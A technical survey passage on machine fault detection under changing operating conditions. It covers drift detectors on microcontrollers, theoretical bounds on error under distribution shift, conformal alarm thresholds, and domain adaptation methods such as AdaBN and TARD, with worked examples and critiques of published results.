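| Information | What points to damage | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Control settings | The readings change but the settings do not | The settings are complete and correct, and faults do not coincide with changes in them |
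| Duration | The change develops within hours | Harmful changes are faster than harmless ones |
| Other units | Only one unit changes | The units share the same surroundings, and faults rarely affect many at once |
| Inspection | A technician finds damage | The damage is visible and has not yet caused a breakdown |

A fault can itself cause a machine's settings to change. If a worn pump delivers less water, for example, the controller may raise its speed to compensate. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* assumes that the operating mode is one of a fixed number and is known at every moment, which suits a machine with a few settings better than one whose speed varies freely. A harmless change can also hide an existing fault, since Han and colleagues note that speed changes can obscure fault patterns in the signal. The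 ship-motor software relied on how long a change lasted, using a CUSUM test and a four-hour delay.

Comparing units fails if a whole production batch has the same defect or a crew services only one of the units, but in many cases it still gives strong evidence. Suppose a motor has a 2% chance of a harmless change and a 0.1% chance of a fault on any given day, and both would cause the same jump in temperature. After a jump, the odds are 20 to 1 that the cause is harmless. If 95% of harmless changes would also affect the neighbouring motors, and those motors show no jump, the odds fall to 1 to 1. An inspection then looks worthwhile, although the only new evidence came from the neighbouring motors.

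*Meets Expectations*, by Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, applies this kind of reasoning to cameras on automated vehicles. It uses a Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. The net includes the rain, scratches on the lens, the contrast and noise of the image, and how often the camera should detect a pedestrian under those conditions. A low detection rate may be normal in heavy rain, but in light rain it suggests a problem with the camera or the network. A drop in detections across a fleet probably means the environment has changed, whereas a drop in one vehicle suggests a problem with that vehicle.

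Borth and colleagues also use later observations to check earlier ones. If the camera detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, the program can check whether the camera should already have detected the pedestrian at 20 metres. A maintenance team could do the same with stored vibration data once a technician has confirmed a damaged bearing. Borth and colleagues worked with simulated driving scenes, so their approach has yet to be shown to be useful for machinery. Someone would also have to supply the probabilities.

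### Harmful and harmless shifts

A correct report of a change may be useless to the crew if the fault detector still works. Suppose its false alarm rate is 1% at half load and 6% at full load, and the motor spends 90% of its time at half load and the rest at full load. The overall rate is 1.5%. If the plant raises the time at full load from 10% to 80%, the rate rises to 5%. If it stops using full load, the rate falls to 1%. A drift detector that monitors the load would report both changes.

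*Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps* (Luys and Verbeke) describes methods that avoid this by tracking the model's error rate. The Drift Detection Method issues a warning when the error rate rises significantly above its earlier level and reports a drift if it rises further. A variant measures the distance between successive errors, which makes it better at finding gradual changes but worse at finding sudden ones. ADWIN can also monitor the error rate. But these methods need the equipment's true health state soon after each decision, and a plant rarely has it. Inspections that follow an alarm reveal little about the faults the detector missed.

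The calculation for the two loads estimates the error without new labels. The engineer measures the error rate at each load once, then weights it by how often each load now occurs. This works for covariate shift, where the error rate at each load stays the same, and only for loads that the old test covered. If a new fan changes what a temperature indicates about a fault, the estimate will be wrong, and the engineer won't be able to tell from the estimate itself. Another method estimates the network's accuracy from its average confidence, so 98% confidence means an expected error of 2%. The overconfidence described above makes this error estimate too low.

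The share of readings that raise an alarm is easier to use. When faults are very rare, nearly all alarms are false, so this share is a good estimate of the false alarm rate. A sudden drop in alarms, like the one that an offset of −1 caused in the earlier example, is a strong sign that the detector now misses more faults. If the detector raised almost no false alarms to begin with, there will be no such drop to see.

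### Monitoring on small devices

The survey *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls changes in normal behaviour a major difficulty for devices that cannot receive regular updates. It recommends judging detectors by speed, memory use and adaptability as well as accuracy.

The simplest monitors need almost no memory. *Fully Autonomous Z-Score-Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs* (2026) describes a microcontroller that computes the mean and standard deviation of its readings during an initial phase, then measures how many standard deviations each new reading is from that mean. The device needs no external computer, but its baseline reflects only the conditions in the initial phase. If the machine runs at half load during that phase, full load may later look like a fault. If the machine is already damaged, the damage becomes part of the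 baseline.

Computing a distance over many features takes more computation. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) tests the Mahalanobis distance on a microcontroller, using the state of a recurrent network. Computing the distance once, at the end of a recording of 195 windows, added less than 1% to the average time per window, but the program has no score until then. Computing it for every window gives an earlier warning but takes longer. The researchers used the chip's data sheet to estimate energy use at about 75 microjoules per millisecond, based on 22.6 milliamperes at 3.3 volts. They left out the work of turning raw signals into features, so a complete monitor would use more energy.

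Luys and Verbeke built a drift detector for small devices and tested it on a motor with three exchangeable bearings: one good, one damaged and one misaligned. An encoder, the first half of an autoencoder, reduces each input to two numbers, which a classifier uses to predict the state of the bearing. The device stores the centre and spread of these numbers for each state, and flags a reading that lies too far from the centre of the predicted state. To catch gradual changes, it also shifts that centre slightly with each accepted reading and checks how far the centre has moved. If the share of flagged readings among the last ten or so passes a limit, the device reports drift.

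In the test, the motor's speed changed from 10 to 30 turns a second, back to 10, then to 30 again. The table compares the method with D3, which trains a second classifier to tell old readings from new ones and reports a drift if that classifier succeeds.

| | Latent-space detector | D3 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average delay | 2.7 samples | 8.5 samples |
| False detections | 0 | 0 |

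The latent-space detector used 224 kB of memory on average and was about 23 times as fast as D3. When the motor returned to a known speed, the latent-space detector could switch back to the earlier model at once. D3 had to collect new data each time, and the recording ended before D3 could detect the last change.

Three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and tripling a motor's speed is a large change. Luys and Verbeke also tuned both methods on the same data they used to compare them. One of the two best settings for their detector reports a drift after a single flagged reading out of ten, so it has no protection against an isolated outlier. They shuffled the readings within each speed so that all three bearings would appear in any new training data. This removed the correlation between neighbouring readings that makes drift detection slow and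 unreliable in practice. The delay of 2.7 samples therefore does not correspond to a time on a real machine.

Luys and Verbeke also ran the test on a laptop rather than a typical sensor node. The 224 kB is more than the working memory of the solar inverter's chip (133 kB) or the grinder node (64 kB). They plan to shrink the networks for microcontrollers. Their program also averaged every 100 vibration readings into one, which left 100 values a second. That is too few to represent the 107 Hz vibration that an outer-ring pit produces in a 6205 bearing at 30 turns a second.

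When the device detects an unknown condition, it sends new readings to a server, where someone has to label them before the classifier can learn from them. A type of fault absent from the training data could trigger the same procedure, because its readings may also lie far from every stored centre.

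## Can the loss of reliability be bounded in advance?

A drift detector can report a change only after it has happened, but an engineer needs to know before installing a fault detector how much its error rates could rise. Several theorems limit this increase, and each requires some knowledge of the new conditions. The limits are tightest when the conditions all appeared in training and only their frequencies change.

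### When only the mix of conditions changes

The earlier weighted average for two loads works for any number of them. With error rates of 0.1% at low load, 0.5% at medium and 4% at high, and 70%, 25% and 5% of the time spent at each, it gives

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.395%

If the mix changes to 20%, 30% and 50%, the same sum gives 2.17%. Even if nobody can predict the mix, the overall rate can't exceed 4%, because an average can't be larger than the largest value in it.

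The new figure is less certain than the old one. If 10,000 independent test cases followed the old mix, only 500 came from high load, and those 500 carry half the weight in the new average. The standard error of the overall rate therefore grows from 0.06 to 0.44 percentage points. An engineer who expects more work at high load should run more tests there.

Zhao and colleagues, who wrote a network's failure probability as an integral over the operational profile, turn this sum into a general method. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and compute

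λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the error rate in that cell. Unlabelled readings are enough to estimate Opᵢ, and most plants have plenty of those. Estimating λᵢ is harder because someone has to know the correct label. In their main example, the inputs are points in a square of 250 × 250 cells, so small that all points in a cell should share one label. If a cell contains no labelled data, the network's own majority vote serves as the correct label. A network that gets every point in such a cell wrong would appear perfect there.

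This may be one reason the method estimated an error rate of 0.49% for a network that got 1.8% of its test points wrong. Zhao and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, but their formula gives 0.88% with the variance in their results table. Either the table lists standard deviations as variances, or the limit is too low.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with 250 steps each would give about 10²⁴ cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest examining only the most common cells, for example those that cover 99% of the operational profile, and assuming that the network always fails in the others. In that example, the assumption alone adds one percentage point to the limit, 100 times a required miss rate of 0.01%. A longer version of the work, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*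 (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), instead uses a random sample of small regions around the recorded data. This avoids adding a fixed amount to the limit, but it provides no evidence about unrecorded conditions.

### When no reading becomes much more common

Write S(x) for the probability density of reading x in the old conditions (the source) and T(x) for its density in the new ones (the target). Suppose T(x) is never more than k times S(x), and each reading still means the same health state. If I(x) is 1 where the detector is wrong and 0 elsewhere, then

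∫ I(x) T(x) dx ≤ k · ∫ I(x) S(x) dx

so the error rate can grow at most k-fold. In the load example, high load becomes ten times as common and the other loads change less, so k is 10 and the limit is 3.95%. That is well above the true 2.17%, but the calculation needs only the old overall error rate, not the rate at each load.

Using this limit to meet a strict requirement takes many test cases. To guarantee a miss rate of 0.01% with k = 10, the engineer has to demonstrate a rate of 0.001% in the old conditions. By the 3/n rule, that takes 300,000 independent faulty cases without a miss.

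Sometimes no finite k exists. Suppose a motor's load follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the mean then rises to 60%. The ratio T(x)/S(x) is 1.6 at a load of 60%, 12 at 80% and 90 at 100%, and it grows without limit as x increases.

Importance weighting uses the actual ratio at each reading instead of the largest one. The engineer multiplies each error in the old test by T(x)/S(x) and averages over all the test cases. In the load example, the weights are 0.29, 1.2 and 10, and the result is again 2.17%. Large weights make the estimate noisy, so the 10,000 weighted test cases give an estimate about as precise as 1,850 unweighted ones would.

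The method fails where the old data contain no readings, because S(x) is zero there and the ratio is undefined. A weighted average of old test cases leaves out such readings. If 5% of the new readings come from a load that nobody tested, the detector could be wrong on all of them, so a safe limit on its error rate has to include all five percentage points.

### When only the size of the shift is known

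The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. A detector error is such an event, so its probability can rise between training and deployment by at most this distance. The limit also covers concept drift if the distance is measured between the joint distributions of reading and health state.

Shifting normally distributed readings by a twentieth of their standard deviation is enough to produce a distance of 0.02. That distance permits a rise of two percentage points, so a miss rate of 0.01% could become 2.01%, about 200 times the requirement. The actual effect may be far smaller. In the earlier example with an alarm limit at three standard deviations, this shift raises the false alarm rate only from 0.135% to 0.159%. The bound is loose because it must also cover the case in which the whole change falls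 on readings that the detector gets wrong.

Bounding the miss rate requires the distance between old and new faulty cases alone. If one case in 10,000 is faulty, the faulty readings could change completely and the distance between all old and all new cases would be only 0.0001. The detector could therefore miss every fault when the distance over all cases is 0.02. Redko and colleagues also note that no finite sample is enough to estimate the distance for arbitrary distributions.

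### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced total variation with a distance that depends on the type of detector. In the form that Redko and colleagues give, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + d/2 + 4 · √((2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ for every detector of the chosen type, such as those that compare a weighted sum of ten features with a limit.

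The source error is the detector's error rate in the old conditions, which an ordinary test can estimate.

Half the distance, d/2, is the largest difference between source and target readings in how often two detectors of the chosen type disagree. It never exceeds the total variation distance, because it ignores changes in the readings that don't affect how often any pair of these detectors disagrees. Engineers can estimate d/2 without labels by training a classifier to tell source readings from target readings. If the best classifier misclassifies 45% of the source readings and 45% of the target readings, d/2 is 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.1, which adds ten percentage points to the bound.

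The square-root term allows for chance in that estimate. It depends on m, the number of unlabelled readings from each side, and on v, the largest number of points that detectors of this type can label in every possible way. For a weighted sum of ten features, v is 11. With 100,000 independent readings from each side and δ = 5%, the term is 21 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 percentage points would take about a trillion readings from each side.

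The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single detector of this type can reach. (It is unrelated to the failure probability λ used earlier.) Suppose half the machines at the old site are healthy and run at 60 °C, and the other half are faulty and run at 80 °C. At the new site, healthy machines run at 80 °C, while faulty ones lose their load and run at 60 °C. The temperature readings have the same distribution at both sites, so d is zero. But a detector that classifies a reading correctly at one site misclassifies the same reading at the other, so λ is 100%.

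Estimating λ requires labelled readings from the target, and an engineer with enough of them to do so could measure the detector's target error directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining what a successful transfer requires than for calculating a limit on that error.

### What nobody can guarantee without target labels

A better theorem could not remove these requirements. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied methods that learn from labelled training (source) data and unlabelled deployment (target) data. They considered three assumptions: the unlabelled readings are similar in training and deployment, a single detector of the chosen type does well in both, and every reading means the same in both (covariate shift). If either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions are not enough. For any learning method and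 any amount of data, there is a case that satisfies them in which the method has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on half or more of the target readings. This result applies even to a simple alarm limit.

Redko and colleagues describe an artificial case that shows how little covariate shift guarantees. Suppose rounding makes the old sensor output only odd numbers and the new one only even numbers, and all the old machines were healthy while all the new ones are faulty. Covariate shift holds because no reading comes from both sensors. The two sets of readings are also similar, since any range of values contains nearly the same share of each, yet no alarm limit works for both sensors.

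Reweighting the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Another of their examples can be adapted to a vibration sensor. The old readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only those from 0.85 to 0.95 came from faulty machines. The best single alarm limit is 0.85, which gives false alarms above 0.95. The new unit's readings are all above 0.95, so reweighted training uses only the old readings in that range. Those all came from healthy machines, so the limit moves up to 1. If the new unit is healthy, this removes every false alarm. If it is damaged, the new limit misses every fault, while the old one would have caught them all. The training data are the same in both cases.

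Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that a method can need a very large number of readings even under very favourable assumptions. In the version that Redko and colleagues give, the target readings are either all healthy or all faulty, and the method only has to find out which. Every reading is at least half as common in the source as in the target, and covariate shift holds. A single inspection at the target would settle the question, but without one, the number of readings needed grows with the square root of the number of possible readings. For three features stored with 16 bits each, a method that is allowed to be wrong on 10% of the readings and to fail altogether 10% of the time needs at least 13 million readings.

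### A conformal alarm threshold

Conformal prediction does not try to measure the distance between old and new conditions. It uses recorded scores to set a threshold that limits the false alarm rate, provided that new healthy cases resemble the recorded ones. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the idea to industrial processes. For an alarm threshold, the steps are:

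1. Train a model of healthy behaviour on one part of the healthy data.
2. Run the model on n other healthy cases, the calibration set, and record their scores.
3. Choose a tolerated false alarm rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds the threshold.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. If a new healthy case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 1,000 scores is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. Only the ten highest ranks trigger an alarm, so the false alarm rate is 1%.

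The argument does not depend on how good the network is. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) calls the guarantee "largely independent" of the model that produces the scores. Even a detector with random scores would satisfy it, but would catch only 1% of faults. To limit the miss rate in the same way, an engineer needs a calibration set of faulty cases. A limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 of them, which few plants could collect.

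The grinder's threshold came from the training windows. Taking it from separate calibration windows would have improved it, but would not have prevented the effect of remounting the sensor.

The guarantee holds only on average, over both calibration sets and conditions. One calibration set may give a lower or higher error rate than another, and with 999 cases the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points. The error rate can also differ between conditions, so the overall rate rises if harder conditions become more frequent, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes.

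### Conformal prediction under shift

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) combined conformal prediction with importance weighting. Their method weights each calibration score in proportion to T(x)/S(x). It weights the new case the same way and treats its score as infinitely high. If covariate shift holds and the ratio is exactly right, the average guarantee applies to the new conditions. But a new reading with a weight of 10 can trigger an alarm at α = 1% only if there are about 990 calibration cases, compared with 99 for an unweighted threshold.

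Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021) adjust the threshold after every case. Their method replaces the fixed α with a working value a, which it updates by

a_(t+1) = a_t + γ · (α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. A false alarm lowers a, which raises the threshold. Over T cases, the average false alarm rate stays within (1 + γ) / (γT) of α, whatever the data look like. With γ = 0.005 and the grinder's 14,400 windows a day, that is 1.4 percentage points after one day and about 0.05 after 30 days.

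A long-run average allows errors to cluster. A false alarm rate of 1% over a week could mean 1.7 hours of continuous false alarms and none the rest of the time. The method also requires a record of which alarms were false. If the software counts every alarm as false, a lasting fault soon pushes the threshold so high that only about 1% of the faulty windows raise an alarm.

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption of exchangeability and added a penalty instead. As Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply the result to alarms,

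false alarm rate ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (Σ wᵢ + 1)

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 for calibration case i, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of scores and that of the same sequence with the new score and score i swapped. If every dᵢ is 0.02, the penalty is almost two percentage points, so the same difficulty arises for strict requirements.

Giving recent cases more weight can reduce the penalty if conditions change gradually. But if each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.99, the weights add up to at most 100, so the detector can't work with an α below about 1%.

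| Method | What it needs | Limit on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | calibration cases exchangeable with new ones | α on average |
| Tibshirani and colleagues | covariate shift and the exact density ratio | α on average in the new conditions |
| Gibbs and Candès | the true state after each case | close to α over the long run |
| Barber and colleagues | weights chosen without looking at the scores | α plus a penalty for the shift |

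*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the classifier's own predictions in place of the missing labels on target data. The guarantee depends on the classifier's loss on the source data and on a limit to how far the readings of each class have shifted. For a motor at a new site, someone would have to supply that limit without labels.

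### Measured coverage

For a classifier, conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels, and coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right one. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study on COVID-19, reports that with a target of 90%, coverage ranged from 84% to 99.9% on validation data but from 12% to 100% on later test data. Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès) restored the average coverage but made the sets much less informative.

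Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, measured coverage on bearings. They trained five networks on the Case Western data and tested them on data from Southeast University in China, then did the reverse. The networks classified bearings as healthy or as having one of three types of damage. Their accuracy was 24% to 36%, where guessing would give 25%.

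Coverage nevertheless met its target. Mei and colleagues had calibrated the sets on half of the target data, using its labels, and tested them on the other half. The two halves were exchangeable because the split was random, so the result confirms the theorem but doesn't show that coverage would hold on a machine without labelled data. At 90% coverage, the sets contained an average of 3.0 to 3.8 of the four labels. Including each label at random with 90% probability would give the same coverage with an average of 3.6 labels, and three of the ten results had larger sets than that.

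Coverage doesn't limit false alarms here either. Mei and colleagues report a fault whenever the prediction set contains any fault label, and any set with three of the four labels contains at least two fault labels. A healthy machine could therefore set off an alarm even when its set correctly includes "healthy".

Martinez Gil and colleagues tested an adaptive alarm threshold on seven collections of time series, few of them from machines. Their method learns how much weight to give past scores so that the actual false alarm rate matches the chosen one. With three forecasting models, a fixed conformal threshold had a calibration error, a measure of the mismatch between the two rates, of 3.8–4.4 percentage points. The adaptive threshold reduced it to 2.5–2.9 points, which is still large for anyone who wants a false alarm rate of 1%.

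The reported false alarm rates also fell, from 11–12% to about 8%. However, Martinez Gil and colleagues chose each threshold afterwards, using the labels to get the best F1, so these rates don't show what a plant would get from a threshold chosen in advance. The group also notes that the method adapts quickly to anomalous readings, and considers this helpful because it reduces alarms. On a machine with a lasting fault, the same adaptation could silence the detector.

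### Proofs and training for a specified set

Formal verification proves that a network behaves as required for every input in a specified set. Suppose a small network computes the score max(0, 2v − 3c) from vibration v and current c, and the alarm limit is 4. If v lies between 2 and 3 and c between 0.9 and 1.1, the highest possible score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 0.9 = 3.3, so the detector can't raise an alarm for any input in that range, tested or not.

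Verification software for larger networks can pass such ranges from layer to layer, which is fast but often overestimates the highest score. It can also use a logic solver to search for a counterexample, but Dong and colleagues note that solvers struggle as networks and their inputs get larger. They also expect such software to verify only regions smaller than the cells in their own method. They would then count the rest of each cell as errors.

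The proof covers only the network. An engineer must also know that healthy machines stay within the specified range to rule out false alarms, and that no faulty machine produces readings there to rule out missed faults. Zhao and colleagues assume a minimum distance between inputs with different labels, which may suit photographs better than sensor readings. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) simulated ten types of failure in a motor-driven valve for a space launcher. Only three were separable, and healthy recordings overlapped with most of the others. Where healthy and faulty readings overlap, a proof about the network cannot guarantee that its alarms are correct.

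Distributionally robust training also starts from a specified set, in this case a set of distributions. It minimises the highest average loss that any distribution in the set would produce, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. If the set contains every possible mix of data from three loads, the worst mix consists entirely of data from the load with the highest loss, so training concentrates on that load.

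In the load example, this might change the error rates from 0.1%, 0.5% and 4% to 0.8%, 0.9% and 1.5%. The overall rate for the original mix would rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, but no mix could push it above 1.5%. Adversarial training is similar, with a set that contains small changes to each training input.

Neither method protects against changes outside the set it covers. If a verified range ends at a vibration level of 3 and a healthy motor reaches 3.2 on a softer floor, the proof no longer applies. Training for every mix of three loads does not prepare the detector for a worn sensor that responds less strongly at all of them.

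Enlarging the set helps only up to a point. If it includes both the old and the new fan from the earlier example, and no sensor reading indicates which one is installed, whatever the detector outputs at 95 °C will be wrong for one of the two motors.

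## Can the detector adapt without learning to ignore faults?

Engineers often try to adjust a detector to conditions absent from its training data, because nobody can guarantee how a fixed detector will perform in them. Domain adaptation adjusts a model trained on data from one set of conditions (the source) so that it works in another (the target), usually with few or no target labels. Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the model while it is in use. No method can succeed in every case without target labels, so each one relies on assumptions about the data it receives.

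| Method | Data from the target | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | some labelled readings | the labels cover the faults and conditions to come |
| Feature alignment | many unlabelled readings, used together with the source data | faults are about equally common on both sides |
| Training on many domains | none | the target resembles the conditions in training |
| New normalisation statistics (AdaBN) | a batch of unlabelled readings | the batch has a similar mix of health states to the training data |

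Fine-tuning continues training on labelled target readings, as the maker of the solar inverter did with false alarms from customers' roofs. Chavan, Réhault and Rist (2023), in *Transfer learning methodology for machine learning based fault detection and diagnostics*, moved simple models, including decision trees, from one district-heating substation to three others, where users labelled individual readings. The transferred trees caught 99% of the faulty readings on average, compared with 43% for trees trained from scratch at each site, and needed 77 labels instead of 119, but their precision fell from 99% to 83%. The group had added the same type of fault, an artificial drop in hot-water temperature, to the data from both the old and the new sites, so the trees had already learned it.

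Feature alignment trains a network to minimise

(error on labelled source readings) + λ · (distance between source and target features)

where the constant λ sets the balance. The distance is often the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which also serves as a drift test. Adversarial training instead uses a second network that learns to tell source features from target features, and trains the first network to make them indistinguishable. Both approaches can fail if the shares of faults differ. Suppose half the source readings are faulty, the detector labels them all correctly, and the new machine is healthy. If training makes the two sets of features match exactly, the detector will raise an alarm on half of the healthy machine's readings.

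Training on many domains avoids the need for target data. However, *Practical Test-Time Domain Adaptation for Industrial Condition Monitoring by Leveraging Normal-Class Data* (Goodarzi and Schütze, 2025) cites comparisons in which many methods designed for this did no better than ordinary training. It also cites a proof that, however much data each domain supplies, the number of different domains needed grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated excess error.

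AdaBN, short for adaptive batch normalisation, is the simplest of the four. Many networks contain layers that rescale each internal feature x to

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data, and γ and β are learned constants. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) replaces μ and σ with the values from the target and leaves everything else as it was. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), the idea rests on the assumption that the weights hold what the network knows about the task, while μ and σ hold what it knows about the domain. *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning for Fault Diagnosis* (2019) applied the method to machines.

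### How an update absorbs a fault

Suppose one internal feature rises with vibration. On healthy source readings it has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the detector raises an alarm if the normalised value (x − μ) / σ exceeds 3. At a new load, the healthy mean rises to 14. The old statistics normalise this mean to 2, so 16% of healthy readings cause false alarms. AdaBN computes a new μ of 14 from a healthy batch, which brings the false alarm rate back to 0.1%.

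Now suppose the load stays the same, but a fault raises the feature's mean from 10 to 20. With the old statistics, a typical faulty reading has a normalised value of 5, and the detector catches 98% of them. If 10% of the next batch is faulty, an update has the following effect:

1. The batch mean rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11.
2. The variance rises from 4 to 4 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 13, because the batch now contains two separate groups. The standard deviation is therefore 3.6.
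3. A typical faulty reading now has a normalised value of (20 − 11) / 3.6 = 2.5, which is below the alarm limit.

| Faulty share of the batch | μ | σ | Typical faulty reading, normalised | Faulty readings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 98% |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 95% |
| 5% | 10.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 62% |
| 10% | 11 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 18% |
| 50% | 15 | 5.4 | 0.9 | almost none |
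| 100% | 20 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.1% |

On a machine that runs continuously, a developing fault moves down this table. The batch that includes its onset has a few faulty readings, and later batches contain only faulty readings. The fault's severity hardly matters in those later batches, because subtracting the batch mean removes any change that all the readings share.

Updating the weights can have the same result. An autoencoder that keeps training on a damaged machine's readings learns to reproduce them, so their residuals shrink. *When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma that a fixed model flags healthy readings from new conditions, while a model that learns from every new reading also learns the anomalies.

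### Correcting only for the control settings

Sun and Fink try to keep faults out of the update by basing it on inputs that a fault should not change. Their method, TARD, separates control variables, such as the flow an operator sets, from sensor measurements, such as the resulting pressure. An autoencoder receives both but predicts only the measurements. Its weights stay frozen after training on source data. A small second network, the correction module, uses the control variables to calculate a correction to add to each prediction. This module is trained on healthy target samples, and its normalisation layer keeps updating during use.

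Suppose the autoencoder predicts a pressure of 2.0 bar at a new flow setting, where the pressure in a healthy system is 2.6 bar. The module learns to add 0.6 bar. If a blockage later raises the pressure to 3.1 bar while the flow setting stays the same, the correction stays at 0.6 bar and the residual is 0.5 bar. AdaBN applied to the pressure itself could have absorbed the whole rise.

Sun and Fink tested this on two facilities that pump air and water through pipes and separators. At Cranfield University, the autoencoder was trained on three healthy recordings with varying flows. Experimenters then caused six types of fault, gradually where possible, and the module was trained on 2,500 healthy samples for each type. For the other facility, the source of the PRONTO data set, the autoencoder was trained on 3,000 healthy samples and the module on 500. The table gives F1 scores.

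| Fault | No adaptation | AdaBN | MMD alignment | TARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranfield: air line blocked | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Cranfield: water line blocked | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Cranfield: separator inlet blocked | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Cranfield: bypass open | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Cranfield: slugging (uneven flow) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Cranfield: line pressurised | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
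| PRONTO: air leakage | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| PRONTO: air blockage | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| PRONTO: diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Accuracy and F1 together reveal how many faults each method caught. The share of all test samples that are correctly detected faults is

F1 · (1 − accuracy) / (2 · (1 − F1))

For air leakage, accuracy was 0.81 both without adaptation and with AdaBN, but AdaBN caught only about a third as many leak samples. By the formula, correctly detected leaks made up 15.5% of samples without adaptation, 5.3% with AdaBN and 20.6% with TARD. AdaBN's accuracy stayed the same because it also raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect if its updates had treated the leak as normal operation.

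The same calculation makes the diverted-flow result less impressive. TARD raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.69 and caught roughly 90% or more of the faulty samples, compared with about 6% for the unadapted model. But its accuracy was only 0.72, which implies false alarms on about 40% of the healthy samples, so a crew would probably stop responding to the alarms at the published setting. Sun and Fink set the alarm sensitivity by hand and suggest adjusting it automatically in future.

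TARD was not always the best method. In one steady-state recording of the blocked separator inlet, it had an F1 of 0.34, compared with 0.41 for MMD alignment and 0.32 without adaptation. All the methods missed most of that fault. Sun and Fink think MMD fits steady-state data too closely, which makes it less accurate when conditions change. The module's normalisation layer may also be a handicap in steady running, because if the control settings are constant throughout a batch, subtracting the batch mean removes the information about which settings they are.

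The inputs aren't perfectly separated either, because the control variables at both facilities include measured air inflow, which a blocked or leaking air line can change. The module may then correct for part of the fault.

TARD also needs to start with a healthy machine. If the blockage in the pressure example were already present at installation, the module would learn to add 1.1 bar instead of 0.6, and the detector would treat the blockage as normal. Clearing it would then leave a residual of −0.5 bar, which could set off an alarm on the repaired system. Healthy data were limited even in the experiment, where the three recordings of the blocked inlet contain 2,065 seconds of running before the fault. If the facility logged one sample a second, some of the 2,500 healthy samples must have come from after the fault, when a real detector would already have had to respond.

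### Building a new boundary from healthy data

Healthy readings are easiest to obtain just after installation or maintenance. Goodarzi and Schütze use these readings to build a new boundary around normal operation without retraining the networks. They take several networks already trained on source data with labelled faults, run them on healthy readings from the new conditions, and record the features from each network's last layer. They then rescale the features and keep the two directions of greatest variation for each network. A new reading counts as abnormal if it lies far from its five nearest healthy neighbours.

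The tests covered seven tasks on six data sets, with one source and two targets per task. Changes from source to target included different motor loads, other bearings, a weaker cooler and another pair of sensors. Without adaptation, average accuracy fell from 99.8% on the source to 54% on the targets. With the new boundary, AUROC on the targets averaged 0.99, and a threshold that caught 95% of faults raised false alarms on 3.2% of healthy readings. A version that used conventional signal features instead of neural networks had an average false alarm rate of 15.4%, and 52% in its worst case.

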